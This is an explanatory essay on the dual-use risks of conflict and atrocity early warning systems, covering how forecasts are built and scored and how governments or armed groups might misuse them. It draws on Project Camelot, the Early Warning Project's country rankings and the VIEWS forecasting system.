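# Dual-use risks of machine learning early warning systems for violence and atrocities

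## What early warning systems predict and how a warning can be misused

An early warning system for violence is a routine process that turns data into statements about the risk of future violence or unrest, for people who might act on them. Governments, universities, the United Nations and private companies run such systems. They forecast war deaths, protests, coups, surges of hate speech and mass killing, which means the deliberate killing of civilians from a group in numbers above a threshold defined in each dataset. The systems are meant to protect people. For example, a diplomat who hears of a likely massacre months ahead has more ways to respond. But the same warnings can reach the people planning the massacre, or a government that wants to know where its opponents will gather next.

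Interest in these warnings has risen and fallen over time. *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022), a British government-funded review of eleven systems, traces this history. Work picked up in the 1970s and became more urgent in the 1990s after the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia. After the attacks of September 2001, Western governments moved attention and money to counter-terrorism. The Arab uprisings of the early 2010s then caught many of them unprepared, and the atrocities in Syria, Iraq and Libya renewed interest in early warning.

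### From data to warning

Most systems start from event data, which are records of single violent or protest incidents with the date, place, actors and often the number of deaths. People or software compile these records, largely from news reports, and the totals depend heavily on definitions. For Mexico in 2021, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), a conflict-monitoring organisation, counted 6,739 civilians killed, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 28. ACLED includes attacks by unnamed armed groups, which Uppsala excludes. Automated coding also introduces errors. The software behind one dataset, Phoenix, recorded a news story about a hippo attack at Victoria Falls as a clash between Zimbabwe and the United States. Modellers combine event data with slower-changing indicators such as inequality or democracy scores, and some add social media posts, satellite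 images or reports from local monitors.

A model then searches past cases for patterns that came before violence and applies them to the present. Its forecast is usually a probability or an expected number of deaths, and need not include an explanation of causes. In *Can Deep Learning Predict War, and Should It?*, an essay on a United Nations website, Marwala gives the example of a model that forecasts conflict from rising commodity prices, falling output and online polarisation but cannot distinguish cause from coincidence.

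A forecast becomes a warning when someone decides that it is high enough to pass on. Sweijs and Teer recommend that an organisation set a threshold in advance. When a forecast crosses it, an analyst would write a short brief, a credible messenger would take it to decision-makers, and they would debate whether to act. The recipient may be a foreign ministry, an aid agency, a village or an army, or anyone with an internet connection if the system publishes its forecasts. Lead time is the time between the warning and the event, although some systems count to the first news report of the event instead.

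Forecasts also differ in resolution, the smallest unit to which they apply. The coarsest give the chance that mass killing will begin in a given country next year. Finer forecasts cover one square on a map grid for one month. EMBERS, which forecast protests in Latin America for US intelligence, was finer still, at roughly the level of a city and day. The finest apply to a single person, such as those from a police platform in Xinjiang, in western China, that flags individuals as threats.

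### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall is the share of events that were preceded by a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that were followed by the event. The World Economic Forum's *How big data could anticipate violence and promote peace* (2020) describes a model as correctly forecasting 86% of future conflicts. Read literally, that figure is recall. A model that issued a warning for every place on earth would have 100% recall but very low precision.

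The relationship between precision and recall depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. Suppose a detector catches 90% of events and wrongly flags 1% of non-events. We could apply it to 1,000 city-days, 200 of which have a protest, or to a million people, 100 of whom will carry out an attack.

| | City-days | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
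| Events | 200 protests | 100 future attackers |
| True warnings | 180 | 90 |
| Missed events | 20 | 10 |
| False warnings | 8 | 9,999 |
| Precision | about 96% | about 0.9% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the base rate falls from one in five to one in ten thousand, so its warnings go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. In general, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the base rate. At the lower base rate, for even half of the flagged people to be attackers, false alarms would have to fall from 9,999 to 90, or about one in every 11,000 innocent people.

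Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, hides the problem when the event is rare. This detector classifies 99% of the million people correctly, but one that never flagged anybody would classify 99.99% correctly. Marwala suggests that a conflict model with 80% accuracy can guide preventive diplomacy, while one with 95% might influence military strategy and financial markets. He may well be right that better forecasts bring more power, but for rare events neither percentage means much without the base rate.

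Low precision also does not prevent abuse. An aid agency that receives 111 false alarms for every true one will soon ignore the warnings, but a police force that faces few consequences for mass detention may think it justified to detain 10,089 people to catch 90 attackers, despite the harm to the other 9,999.

If diplomats calm a dispute because of a forecast, the forecast is recorded as a false alarm. Repression can also stop a predicted event from happening. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes regimes that beat or arrest protesters from those that stop protests beforehand, for instance by obstructing public spaces. The paper shows in a formal model that preventive repression makes protest less predictable. It uses this result to derive monthly indices of repression for the whole world from a database of security alerts that give advance warning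 of protests. A run of protest warnings that are not followed by protests can therefore be a sign of preventive repression.

### Four routes to harm

"Dual use" has two common meanings, which Riebe, Schmid and Reuter distinguish in *Creative Uses of IT*. The first, which comes from nuclear technology, is use by both civilians and the military. The second, which the World Health Organization and the life sciences prefer, is use for both benefit and harm. This second sense suits early warning better, because an interior ministry can do as much damage with a forecast as an army can. A tool, dataset or forecast therefore has dual use when some people use it for protection and others for harm. Riebe and colleagues also report the view that information technology should not be grouped with physics, chemistry and biology in discussions of dual use, because it is general-purpose and does no direct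 harm. A forecast does harm indirectly, through a decision by somebody who holds the forecast, the data or the method, and who often repurposes it, meaning they use it for a purpose its builders did not intend.

The most direct way to misuse a forecast is to act on it. Sweijs and Teer quote a forecaster whose model estimates the monthly risk of coups, and who wondered whether Muhammadu Buhari, then newly president of Nigeria, might read the manuscript and prevent his own removal. A less scrupulous leader might try to prevent a coup by crushing dissent, and Sweijs and Teer remark that highly suspicious autocrats do not need more encouragement to do that. *Predicting the onset of armed conflict*, by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, raises the possibility that published forecasts reveal the threshold at which outside intervention becomes likely. An armed group that knew the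 threshold could keep its killing just below it.

Other hostile users may want the underlying data rather than the forecast, so a system's records can be very dangerous even if its forecasts are useless. GESDA mentions misuse by combatants as a risk of large datasets in conflict areas. Some systems rely on monitors who live among the people they report on, and an armed group would see a list of those monitors as a list of informants.

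An organisation can copy the method without access to the original system. Sweijs and Teer point out that any organisation that wants to predict conflict can readily get the programming languages R and Python, and code libraries from sites such as GitHub. They mean to encourage foreign ministries, but a security service can download the same libraries. The Global Center on Cooperative Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention* describes a similar overlap, in which the techniques that sort people's behaviour into "normal" and "harmful" also affect how the UN and others work to prevent violence.

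A government can also cite a score to justify repression it had already decided on for other reasons. Sweijs and Teer warn that even the claim that somebody killed because of a system's results would do damage, through retaliation by the aggrieved group and, later, through distrust of assistance in general. A computed score works well as an excuse because it looks neutral, an impression forecasters sometimes encourage. A political scientist writing for Good Authority, a political science site, objects that conflict forecasting is not value-neutral and that scholars ought to care how decision-makers use or misuse it.

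Sweijs and Teer propose a closed system as a remedy, one that shares its results internally and perhaps with trusted allies. This is a form of access control, meaning any rule or technical step that limits who gets data or forecasts, how soon, and in how much detail. As they acknowledge, the remedy is partial. A closed system keeps outsiders from acting on its forecasts, but they can still copy its method. It also keeps warnings from people in danger and makes it harder for anyone else to check a government's claims about a score.

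Most of these examples describe misuse that is feared rather than documented. Misuse is documented when evidence, such as a leaked file or an official's admission, ties a particular user to a particular harmful use. It is feared when someone describes a plausible path to harm but nobody has shown that anyone took it. The Buhari example is a feared misuse, as are the World Economic Forum's warning that authoritarian governments may use big data for persecution and Marwala's that states could "weaponize" predictive systems to exploit conflict. Sweijs and Teer can document only interference with the inputs. Belarus cut internet access during mass protests, and the Russian authorities spread deliberately false messages on Twitter during the protests of 2011–12. Other misuse may have gone unrecorded, because a commander who consults a public map may leave no trace. But a plausible story is still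 weaker evidence than a documented case, so the two are kept separate in the later cases.

### Project Camelot, 1964–65

The US Army faced this problem long before machine learning. In 1964 it asked the Special Operations Research Office, which it funded at American University in Washington, to find out whether social scientists could model internal war. Rohde (2007) reconstructed the plan from the archives in *Counterinsurgency on Contract*. The model was meant to predict when and how a society would undergo violent change, providing an "early warning system for social revolutions" and procedures for averting them. Researchers would build a first version from existing theory and weigh its variables in 21 case studies of internal wars since 1940. They would then study five countries that looked susceptible to revolution and test the model on a single country. The planners expected to spend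 four to six million dollars over three to four years.

In a description reprinted in *Project Camelot and Chile*, the office told scholars that the project's aim was a model that could "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing nations. The aim to "influence" change was the problem, because a good model of revolt would have been equally useful for land reform and counterinsurgency, and Washington would have chosen between them. Jessie Bernard, a sociologist on the project, believed that non-violent means could achieve what revolutionaries sought by violence. Hunt (2007), in *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research*, describes the purpose as finding actions with which the United States and its allies could "prevent or suppress" insurgencies.

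Camelot was cancelled before the research began. In the spring of 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, approached scholars in Chile and told them that the National Science Foundation was funding the project. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then teaching in Santiago, had declined an invitation to join and had a copy of the task statement, which named the Army as sponsor. He exposed the project to his Chilean colleagues. The press on both left and right wrote of a "Pentagon plot", a committee of the Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation, and the US ambassador cabled Washington for an explanation. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled the project on 8 July 1965, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to open.

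Rohde attributes Camelot's cancellation only partly to fear of misuse. The Chilean outcry started the scandal, but in her account the project was cancelled because of a turf war, in which the State Department used the outcry against a Pentagon that had been expanding into foreign policy. The aftermath supports her reading. A new State Department council reviewed 284 studies in its first two years and refused six. Its reviewers considered how a project might damage American diplomacy, and harm to the people under study is not among the criteria that Rohde lists. In its first year the council attached extra conditions to 40% of cases, typically more secrecy or closer coordination with US officials abroad. Military research on insurgency continued, but less of it was public.

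### Why the cases run from coarse to fine

The cases begin with forecasts for whole societies, the scale at which Camelot's planners wanted to work. In *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, presented to a seminar on genocide warning, Ulfelder (2011) argued that statistical models should outperform expert judgement but would never be as precise as one would like for targeting preventive action. That imprecision makes it harder to choose which district to send peacekeepers to, or a militia. A ruler learns little from an estimate that his country has a one in ten chance of mass killing next year, because he has better information about his own intentions. But his police could use a forecast for a particular city and day to decide which square to close. Flagging a named person comes close to ordering an arrest, and that person suffers the consequences if the flag is wrong. Warnings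 about single sites carry a similar risk, because a map of where civilians are in danger can also help attackers find them.

The cases run from countries down to individual people and single sites, in order of how much a hostile user could do with a warning. They end with three attempts at access control. Accuracy does not follow the same order, because it depends on how rare the event is, and new episodes of mass killing are rare even among country-years.

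## The Early Warning Project: publishing which countries risk mass killing

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project. Its main product is an annual public list of countries ranked by the chance that a new mass killing will begin there. Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth, had already built models to estimate this risk for the State Department, foreign governments and non-governmental organisations. He explained in The Dartmouth's *Spotlight on the Early Warning Project* (2024) that he thought the public should have something similar. The project produced its first assessment in 2014 and launched publicly in September 2015.

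The newest edition of the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* came out on 15 December 2025 and covers 2025 and 2026. Myanmar ranks first, followed by Chad, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso.

### What counts as a new mass killing

By the project's definition, an intrastate mass killing occurs when armed groups in a country (soldiers, rebels or militias) deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians there within 12 months for belonging to a particular group. A mass killing is "new" if a different armed group has started killing or the same one has turned on different victims. The previous edition, the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), counted three mass killings that the state was carrying out in Myanmar at the end of 2023, against suspected opponents of the junta, the Rohingya, and ethnic minorities in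 the east. Myanmar's high rank reflects the chance of a fourth and does not measure whether the other three will get worse.

The definition leaves out most killing across borders, including Russian forces' killing of civilians in Ukraine and the civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. The Early Warning Project excludes these cases because it can forecast killing within a country more reliably. Its *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that the project forecasts mass killing because there have been too few genocides for a model to learn from.

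In *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention*, a collection of essays by Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues (2022), the peace researcher Håvard Hegre objects that a fixed threshold wastes information by reducing outcomes to yes or no. If volatile Mali and calm Namibia both have fewer than 1,000 deaths, the model has to treat their outcomes as the same.

### From data to rank

The 2025–26 edition lists 30 predictors, all built from public data. Some change slowly, such as population, region and infant mortality. Others record recent violence, including coup attempts in the past five years, battle deaths and earlier mass killings. A large group comes from Varieties of Democracy, a research project whose data include measures of censorship, party bans and political killings.

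The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*x*ₖ

Here each *x* is a predictor and each *β* is its weight. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit the historical record, which in this case goes back to 1960. With 30 predictors and only one or two new mass killings a year, it would also fit a good deal of coincidence. The project therefore uses a variant called the elastic net, which charges a penalty for large weights:

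*λ* [ *α* Σ|*β*ⱼ| + ½(1 − *α*) Σ*β*ⱼ² ]

The absolute values push the weights of unhelpful predictors to exactly zero, which drops them from the model. The squares shrink the remaining weights and spread them across predictors that rise and fall together. *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *α* sets the balance between its two parts. The project then applies the fitted model to the latest year of data to get a two-year probability for each country, and ranks the countries from highest to lowest.

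This is a modest use of machine learning, though more elaborate methods were available from the start. *A New Statistical Approach to Assessing Risks of State-Led Mass Killing* (2014) describes an early version that used three models. The most accurate in testing was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

None of the weights measures a cause. Countries that have not accepted a protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights have a higher estimated risk, but the project warns that getting them to ratify it would not necessarily prevent mass killing.

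A country's rank also doesn't show how large its risk is. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ranked first in the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* (2018), with about a one in four chance of a mass killing. Afghanistan ranked first in 2023–24 with 6.5%, which Landau's *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment* cites to show that "high" risk is relative. India ranks fourth in the newest edition with 7.5%, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

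The ranks are also unstable. South Sudan jumped from 86th to 18th between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 editions, although its data had barely changed. The project attributed this to small adjustments in the model. A year later, South Sudan was out of the top 30 again. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th in 2024–25, largely because the project had only just recorded a mass killing that began there in 2019. If it takes five years to establish that a mass killing has started, any score for the model's accuracy is provisional.

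The ranking also comes out late, because most of the underlying data appear months after the year they describe. The 2024–25 edition used data for 2023 and came out in December 2024, when nearly half of its forecast period had passed.

### How often the list is right

To test the model, the project fitted it to earlier years and compared its forecasts with what happened in later ones. In any given year, about two out of three countries that went on to have a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30. Picking 30 of the 168 countries at random would, on average, include fewer than one in five.

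The project publishes this average without listing the hits and misses behind it, but the number of false alarms can be roughly estimated from its other figures. Suppose that new mass killings begin in two countries a year. Of the six countries affected over three years, four would be in the top 30 and two outside it. The list would have 90 places over that period, and in 86 of them no new mass killing would have begun that year. Precision would therefore be about 4%, or perhaps twice that if each listing is judged over the full two years of the forecast.

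The project's probabilities may be a little low. For 2024–25 they averaged 1.6% per country over the two years, which implies about 2.7 new mass killings across 168 countries. The historical rate the project cites, 1.4% of countries a year, would give about 4.7 over the same period.

The two-in-three figure comes from a simulation, not from grading the published lists. Those lists are hard to grade as a series because the editions up to 2016 covered only killing by states. Myanmar is one clear success. It topped the ranking at the 2015 launch, as Quartz's *Researchers have mapped countries with high risk of state-led mass atrocities* reported, and the project dates the mass killing of the Rohingya from 2016. But the 2018–19 edition listed Yemen, Turkey and Burundi as countries that had ranked high for several years without a new mass killing. That does not make the forecasts wrong, since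 a country with a 10% risk of mass killing will usually not have one.

The Atrocity Forecasting Project, a rival team of academics in Australia and Norway, did grade its own published list. It had named 15 countries as most at risk of genocide or politicide (the destruction of a political group) in 2011–15. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), in *Genocide Forecasting*, checked the list against three records of what followed and found that the project had anticipated between a third and a half of the events. It had ranked the Central African Republic first using data only up to 2010. The International Crisis Group, which relies on analysts, began to signal serious concern about the country only after a coup in 2013. Probably the best argument for such lists is that they sometimes identify a country that few experts are watching.

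### The 80% figure

Policymakers often hear that models of this kind are 80% accurate. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) told them that certain models had "a demonstrated accuracy of over 80 percent" in identifying political crises early. The figure comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded US government programme that began in 1995.

The Task Force and the Early Warning Project are closely linked. Jay Ulfelder, whose 2011 paper on genocide warning is mentioned above, was the Task Force's research director and later helped lead the museum's project. The Task Force also funded Valentino's earlier model of mass killing. Researchers published the Task Force's method and historical data, but the running forecasts went to government agencies. Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, describes these forecasts as in active use since about 2005.

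The main publication is *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010). It covered much more than mass killing, including civil wars, the collapse of democracies and of central governments, and genocides. Only one of the 141 episodes collected was a politicide on its own. The model had just four predictors: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. Neural networks did not produce substantially better forecasts.

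The researchers matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three countries from the same region that had no outbreak that year. They then set the warning threshold so that the model made errors at about the same rate in both groups. It classified 80.3% of the outbreaks and 81.8% of the quiet cases correctly, which is the source of the "over 80%" figure. One case in four in this sample was an outbreak, so about 60% of the warnings were correct.

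In the real world outbreaks are far rarer. When the researchers simulated forecasts for all eligible countries from 1995 to 2004, the riskiest fifth included 18 of the 21 outbreaks and 233 country-years in which none followed. Recall was 86% and precision 7%. Ulfelder had warned of this with a hypothetical example in which a model that is 80% accurate in this sense would flag 33 countries to catch four of five civil wars. Even at 95%, a level he did not expect to see in his lifetime, more than half of the flagged countries would stay at peace.

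| | Early Warning Project | Political Instability Task Force | Atrocity Forecasting Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | New mass killing | Civil war, regime collapse or genocide | Genocide or politicide |
| Warning | Top 30 countries each year | Riskiest fifth, 1995–2004 | 15 countries, 2011–15 |
| Events preceded by a warning | About 2 in 3 | 18 of 21 | 4 of 9 |
| Warnings followed by an event | About 4 in 90 (estimate) | 18 of 251 | 4 of 15 |

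The last column uses Genocide Watch's count of events; Genocide Watch is a campaign group. Precision looks highest in that column partly because each warning had five years to come true.

The Early Warning Project could also claim 80% accuracy. If we treat the top 30 as countries forecast to have a mass killing and all others as countries forecast not to, the estimate above implies that the list is right about 83% of the time, but an empty list would be right almost 99% of the time.

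Parus Analytics uses "80%" in yet another sense, for the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen country-year with an outbreak higher than a randomly chosen one without. A model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms.

The Task Force's 80% figure also overstates the model's accuracy in later years. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on other periods and found that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the years its makers had used to check it. The model did relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. "80% accurate" was therefore true, in a particular sense, of forecasts of political instability in a favourable decade, but it is a poor description of a list of countries at risk of mass killing.

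### When the likely killer is the government

A warning about mass killing can reach the perpetrators, who are often the government of the listed country. The state is responsible for all three of Myanmar's ongoing mass killings, and for both of those that the project recorded in Ethiopia at the end of 2023. In Burkina Faso and Pakistan, however, rebels or militants are responsible, and the government might be a partner in prevention. The model produces a single estimate per country and does not identify the likely perpetrator, so readers cannot tell from the rank alone whether the government is the likely perpetrator or a possible partner.

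A government planning mass killing would gain little from the ranking. It already knows its own intentions, and it would learn nothing about where its opponents are, because the ranking contains no places, dates or names of groups. Even if the museum kept the ranking secret, a competent statistician could produce something close to it from the same public sources. Forecasts for single map squares raise different problems.

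A low rank may be more useful to such a government than a high one. Venezuela came 81st in 2024–25, mainly because it is in the Americas, although United Nations investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that its government had committed crimes against humanity. A government in that position could cite its rank as evidence of good conduct, or take it as a sign that foreigners were paying attention to other countries. It could also try to improve its rank through reforms on paper. The project's website has a tool that recalculates a country's risk when a user changes one of the inputs. For example, if political killings in Bangladesh became systematic, its estimate for 2024–25 would rise from 4.9% to 8%, and its rank from 13th to 6th. The tool is meant for analysts, but a government could equally use it to find out which reforms on paper would lower its score.

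A high rank might provoke a government to deny the danger, expel monitors or blame a minority. Denial is the easiest, because a country with a 7.5% risk has more than a 92% chance of no new mass killing, and its government could then say that the museum had been wrong. Expelling monitors would have little effect on the ranking, which relies on public datasets, but it would hide evidence and could obstruct the fieldwork behind the project's longer country reports. The project already cautions that its data may not fully reflect conditions in places where governments restrict outside observers, such as Xinjiang. Because the ranking does not identify perpetrators, a government might also blame a minority that it already wants to repress.

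There is evidence that states obstruct people who study atrocities. In the collection by Zapata and colleagues, Victor Okorie of Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria describes countries where institutions refuse ethical approval for research even though witnesses are willing to talk. He also recalls that Nigeria imprisoned the writer Wole Soyinka during its civil war for his views on the killing of Igbo people. These cases make the fears about monitors credible, but the states objected to testimony and fieldwork, and none of the cases involves a statistical ranking. The inference that a published rank would lead to expulsions or the persecution of a minority is fairly weak, because a government intent on either has plenty of other pretexts.

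Secrecy also has dangers. According to Okorie, Britain sent a team to assess the killing in Nigeria, but its members stayed in Lagos, never entered Igbo territory and wrote a report that justified the Nigerian government's blockade. A government that holds the only warning can distort or withhold it when an ally is doing the killing. A public list allows journalists, aid groups and opposition politicians to ask why nobody is acting. The project also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can check its claims, as Bowlsby and colleagues did with the Task Force's published model. The UN and African regional bodies often warn governments in confidence instead, which has different drawbacks.

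The case for publishing a ranking this coarse seems clearly stronger than the case against, mostly because the harm looks small. The evidence of benefit is also thin, although people do use the list. The Global Fragility Act, a US law of 2019, names it among the indicators for choosing priority countries. Campaigners cite it too. On 12 December 2025, the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Trouble Has Horns to Hold* (2025) noted that Ethiopia had been in the top ten for five years running. Three days later, the list's new edition ranked it 13th.

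Whether this work prevents killing is much less certain. Clionadh Raleigh, who founded ACLED, questions in the same collection whether more accurate and timely warnings lead to prevention. Chiara De Franco, who studied seven escalating conflicts, found that officials respond to clear, specific warnings from people they trust. A place on a list of 30 countries is not very specific. The project acknowledges that warnings came before the mass killings of the Rohingya and of civilians in South Sudan and Ethiopia but did not prompt enough early action.

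## VIEWS: open monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict in each country and, for Africa and the Middle East, in each square of a map grid. Uppsala University in Sweden and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run it under the leadership of Håvard Hegre, who objected to fixed death thresholds in the debate on country rankings. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, the system produces new forecasts every month for one to 36 months ahead. Anyone can download the forecasts and the code.

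The forecasts cover deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which supplies the death counts, separately records deliberate attacks on civilians and clashes between non-state armed groups, so a massacre of villagers does not add to the number VIEWS tries to predict.

### From battle reports to map squares

VIEWS adds up Uppsala's best estimates of deaths each month, by country and by grid square. Each square measures half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, about 55 by 55 km near the equator, and 13,110 of them cover Africa and the Middle East. VIEWS assigns a square that straddles a border to the country with the largest share of it, so the square's total can include deaths in another country.

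The models also use event data from ACLED and data on population, climate, natural resources, political institutions and many other factors. Teams in a recent VIEWS forecasting contest received about 100 variables for countries and about as many for squares.

A model learns from past situations whose outcome is already known. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that trains a separate model for each number of months ahead. Forecasting December 2018 from data up to October 2017 requires the 14-month model. That model can learn only from situations up to August 2016, because the outcomes of later ones were still unknown in October 2017.

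VIEWS combines several models into an ensemble because models tend to make different mistakes, and a combination often does better than its members. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) proposed weighting each model in an ensemble of contest entries by the inverse of its error. In an ensemble of two models with errors of 40 and 60, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

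The published figure is an average over possible outcomes, including the possibility that a war ends. Using data up to October 2025, PRIO (2025) forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, although Uppsala had already counted 59,600 there in 2025. The forecast for Sudan was 4,300, compared with about 7,200 deaths recorded in 2025. That forecast had more than doubled within a month. PRIO acknowledges that its forecasts tend to be conservative.

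VIEWS has no forecasts for individual grid squares in Ukraine. In 2024 the team expected to extend the grid to the whole world in 2025, but PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a donor, explains that the database would first need extensive rewriting.

### Who pays for VIEWS and who uses it

Most of VIEWS's funding comes from public research funders, including the European Research Council and the Research Council of Norway. The Complex Risk Analytics Fund, which pools donations, gave $700,000 for an extension that will forecast how many people need humanitarian aid. The UN's commission for Western Asia paid for the expansion to the Middle East, and the UN refugee agency funded work on the Sahel, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. OECD OPSI, an observatory of innovation in government, lists the British foreign ministry as a key partner in the switch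 to forecasting the number of deaths.

The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, but PRIO reports that it is "rarely made privy" to how they do so, because the subject is politically sensitive. PRIO also works with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which is building the forecasts into a system for releasing money before a food crisis. VIEWS also shares its data through a UN humanitarian platform, where more than 2,300 users downloaded it over 5,500 times in 2025.

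### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

In 2023 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to compete at forecasting deaths in state-based conflict, with funding from the German foreign ministry. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models. They forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025 using data up to April 2024, and did the same for the years 2018 to 2023 as a further test.

Each team had to give a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, usually as up to 1,000 simulated values for each place and month. The organisers wanted forecasts that could express a small risk of a catastrophe, which a single expected toll cannot distinguish from steady, low-level violence. For example, a square with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none has an expected toll of 1.2, and so can a square that regularly loses one or two people a month.

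The entries used widely different methods. One team looked for past sequences of deaths that resembled the current one and averaged what followed them. Another modelled countries as moving between states of peace and conflict. Several used transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Drauz and Becker simply used each country's recent death tolls as the range of possible outcomes.

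The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − **1**(*x* ≥ *y*)]² d*x*

Here *y* is the actual number of deaths and *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer. The term **1**(*x* ≥ *y*) equals 0 below the actual number and 1 from there upwards, which is the curve a perfect forecast would have drawn. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasts:

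| Actual deaths | Forecast A: 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 101 | Forecast B: 50% chance of 0, 50% chance of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 | 0.5² × 120 = 30 |
| 101 | 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 | 0.5² × 101 + 0.5² × 19 = 30 |
| Average | 41.41 | 30 |

Forecast B scores better when half the months are violent, but in most places nearly all months are quiet. Suppose 101 people die in one month out of 100 and nobody dies in the other 99. Forecast A then has an average CRPS of 1.82, B still averages 30, and a forecast of zero every month averages 1.01. A forecaster who correctly gave a 1% chance of 101 deaths every month would average 1.00. In general, if *D* deaths occur with probability *p*, always predicting zero scores *pD* on average and stating the true risk scores *p*(1 − *p*)*D*, which is better by only a fraction *p*. Recognising a small risk of disaster therefore barely improves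 the CRPS, although capturing such risks was much of the reason for asking for probabilities.

The organisers' simple benchmarks show the same effect. The table gives their average CRPS for 2018–2023. Scores are much higher for countries than for squares because countries have more deaths.

| Benchmark | Countries | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| The last known month repeats | 158.16 | 2.15 |
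| Range of the past 12 months in the same place | 49.36 | 0.51 |
| Range of the past 12 months in the square and its neighbours | n/a | 0.45 |
| Random months from anywhere in the past 20 years | 56.17 | 0.45 |

For countries, the benchmark based on the past 12 months clearly did best. The one that repeated the last known month did badly, mostly because it carried the very high death tolls of October 2022 through all of 2023. For squares, the benchmark that predicted peace everywhere tied with the best of the others. A secondary score, which depends on the probability a forecast gave to roughly the right number of deaths, separated the benchmarks better. On that score, where lower is also better, the 12-month benchmark scored 0.65 for countries and the peace benchmark scored 1.59.

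In February 2025, PRIO reported that the 12-month benchmark, nicknamed "Conflictology", was ahead of every entry in the live competition, including the transformers, for both countries and squares. This was an interim result, as the live test had several months left.

Mittermaier and colleagues, whose models had come closest to beating the history-based benchmarks for squares, later reported beating those benchmarks with very few exceptions. The margins were small, but the team argues from simulations that when data contain so many zeros, a small difference in score can reflect a sizeable gain in accuracy. The models' advantage was clearest in countries and years with some violence. More complex models probably improve forecasts, but much less than their complexity might suggest.

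### Why the start of violence is harder to forecast

Hegre and colleagues observe that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places. In an earlier VIEWS competition, most entries did worse on common measures than a model that always predicted no change.

Mittermaier and colleagues trace the problem largely to the available data. Conflict history is often the only information that is both local and up to date, and it dominates most models. Where fighting is under way, last month's deaths help predict next month's. But a grid square with no recent deaths has only zeros in its record, as do thousands of others that will stay peaceful. Poverty, terrain and political exclusion can help identify places at risk, but they change too slowly to show which month violence will start. The timing may depend on a commander's plans, which no public dataset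 contains. Current systems are therefore much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will begin.

Outbreaks are also rare at this resolution. In the year from August 2024, 77 countries, about 40% of the total, had at least one conflict death, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a new model against VIEWS. But fewer than 0.4% of square-months have any deaths in state-based conflict. At that base rate, about 27% of warnings from the example detector in the introduction (90% recall, 1% false alarm rate) would be correct, and most of those would be for places where people were already fighting.

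ConflictForecast, a separate system that also entered the challenge, uses news coverage to forecast conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that summarised the entries, describes its method. An algorithm groups the words of more than six million newspaper articles into 15 topics, based on which words tend to appear together. A random forest then combines the topics with conflict history. Reports of political tension can increase before anyone dies, so news coverage can change while the death count stays at zero. Earlier work by two of the system's developers, Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, found that such topics helped to predict escalation even in countries with no previous conflict. ConflictForecast was not among the leaders PRIO named in February 2025, but a ranking across all places and months gives little information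 about how well a system predicts outbreaks.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of ten in 2024. PRIO does not say how well a forecaster would have done by repeating the previous year's list. That method would probably have done well too, since large wars usually last more than a year.

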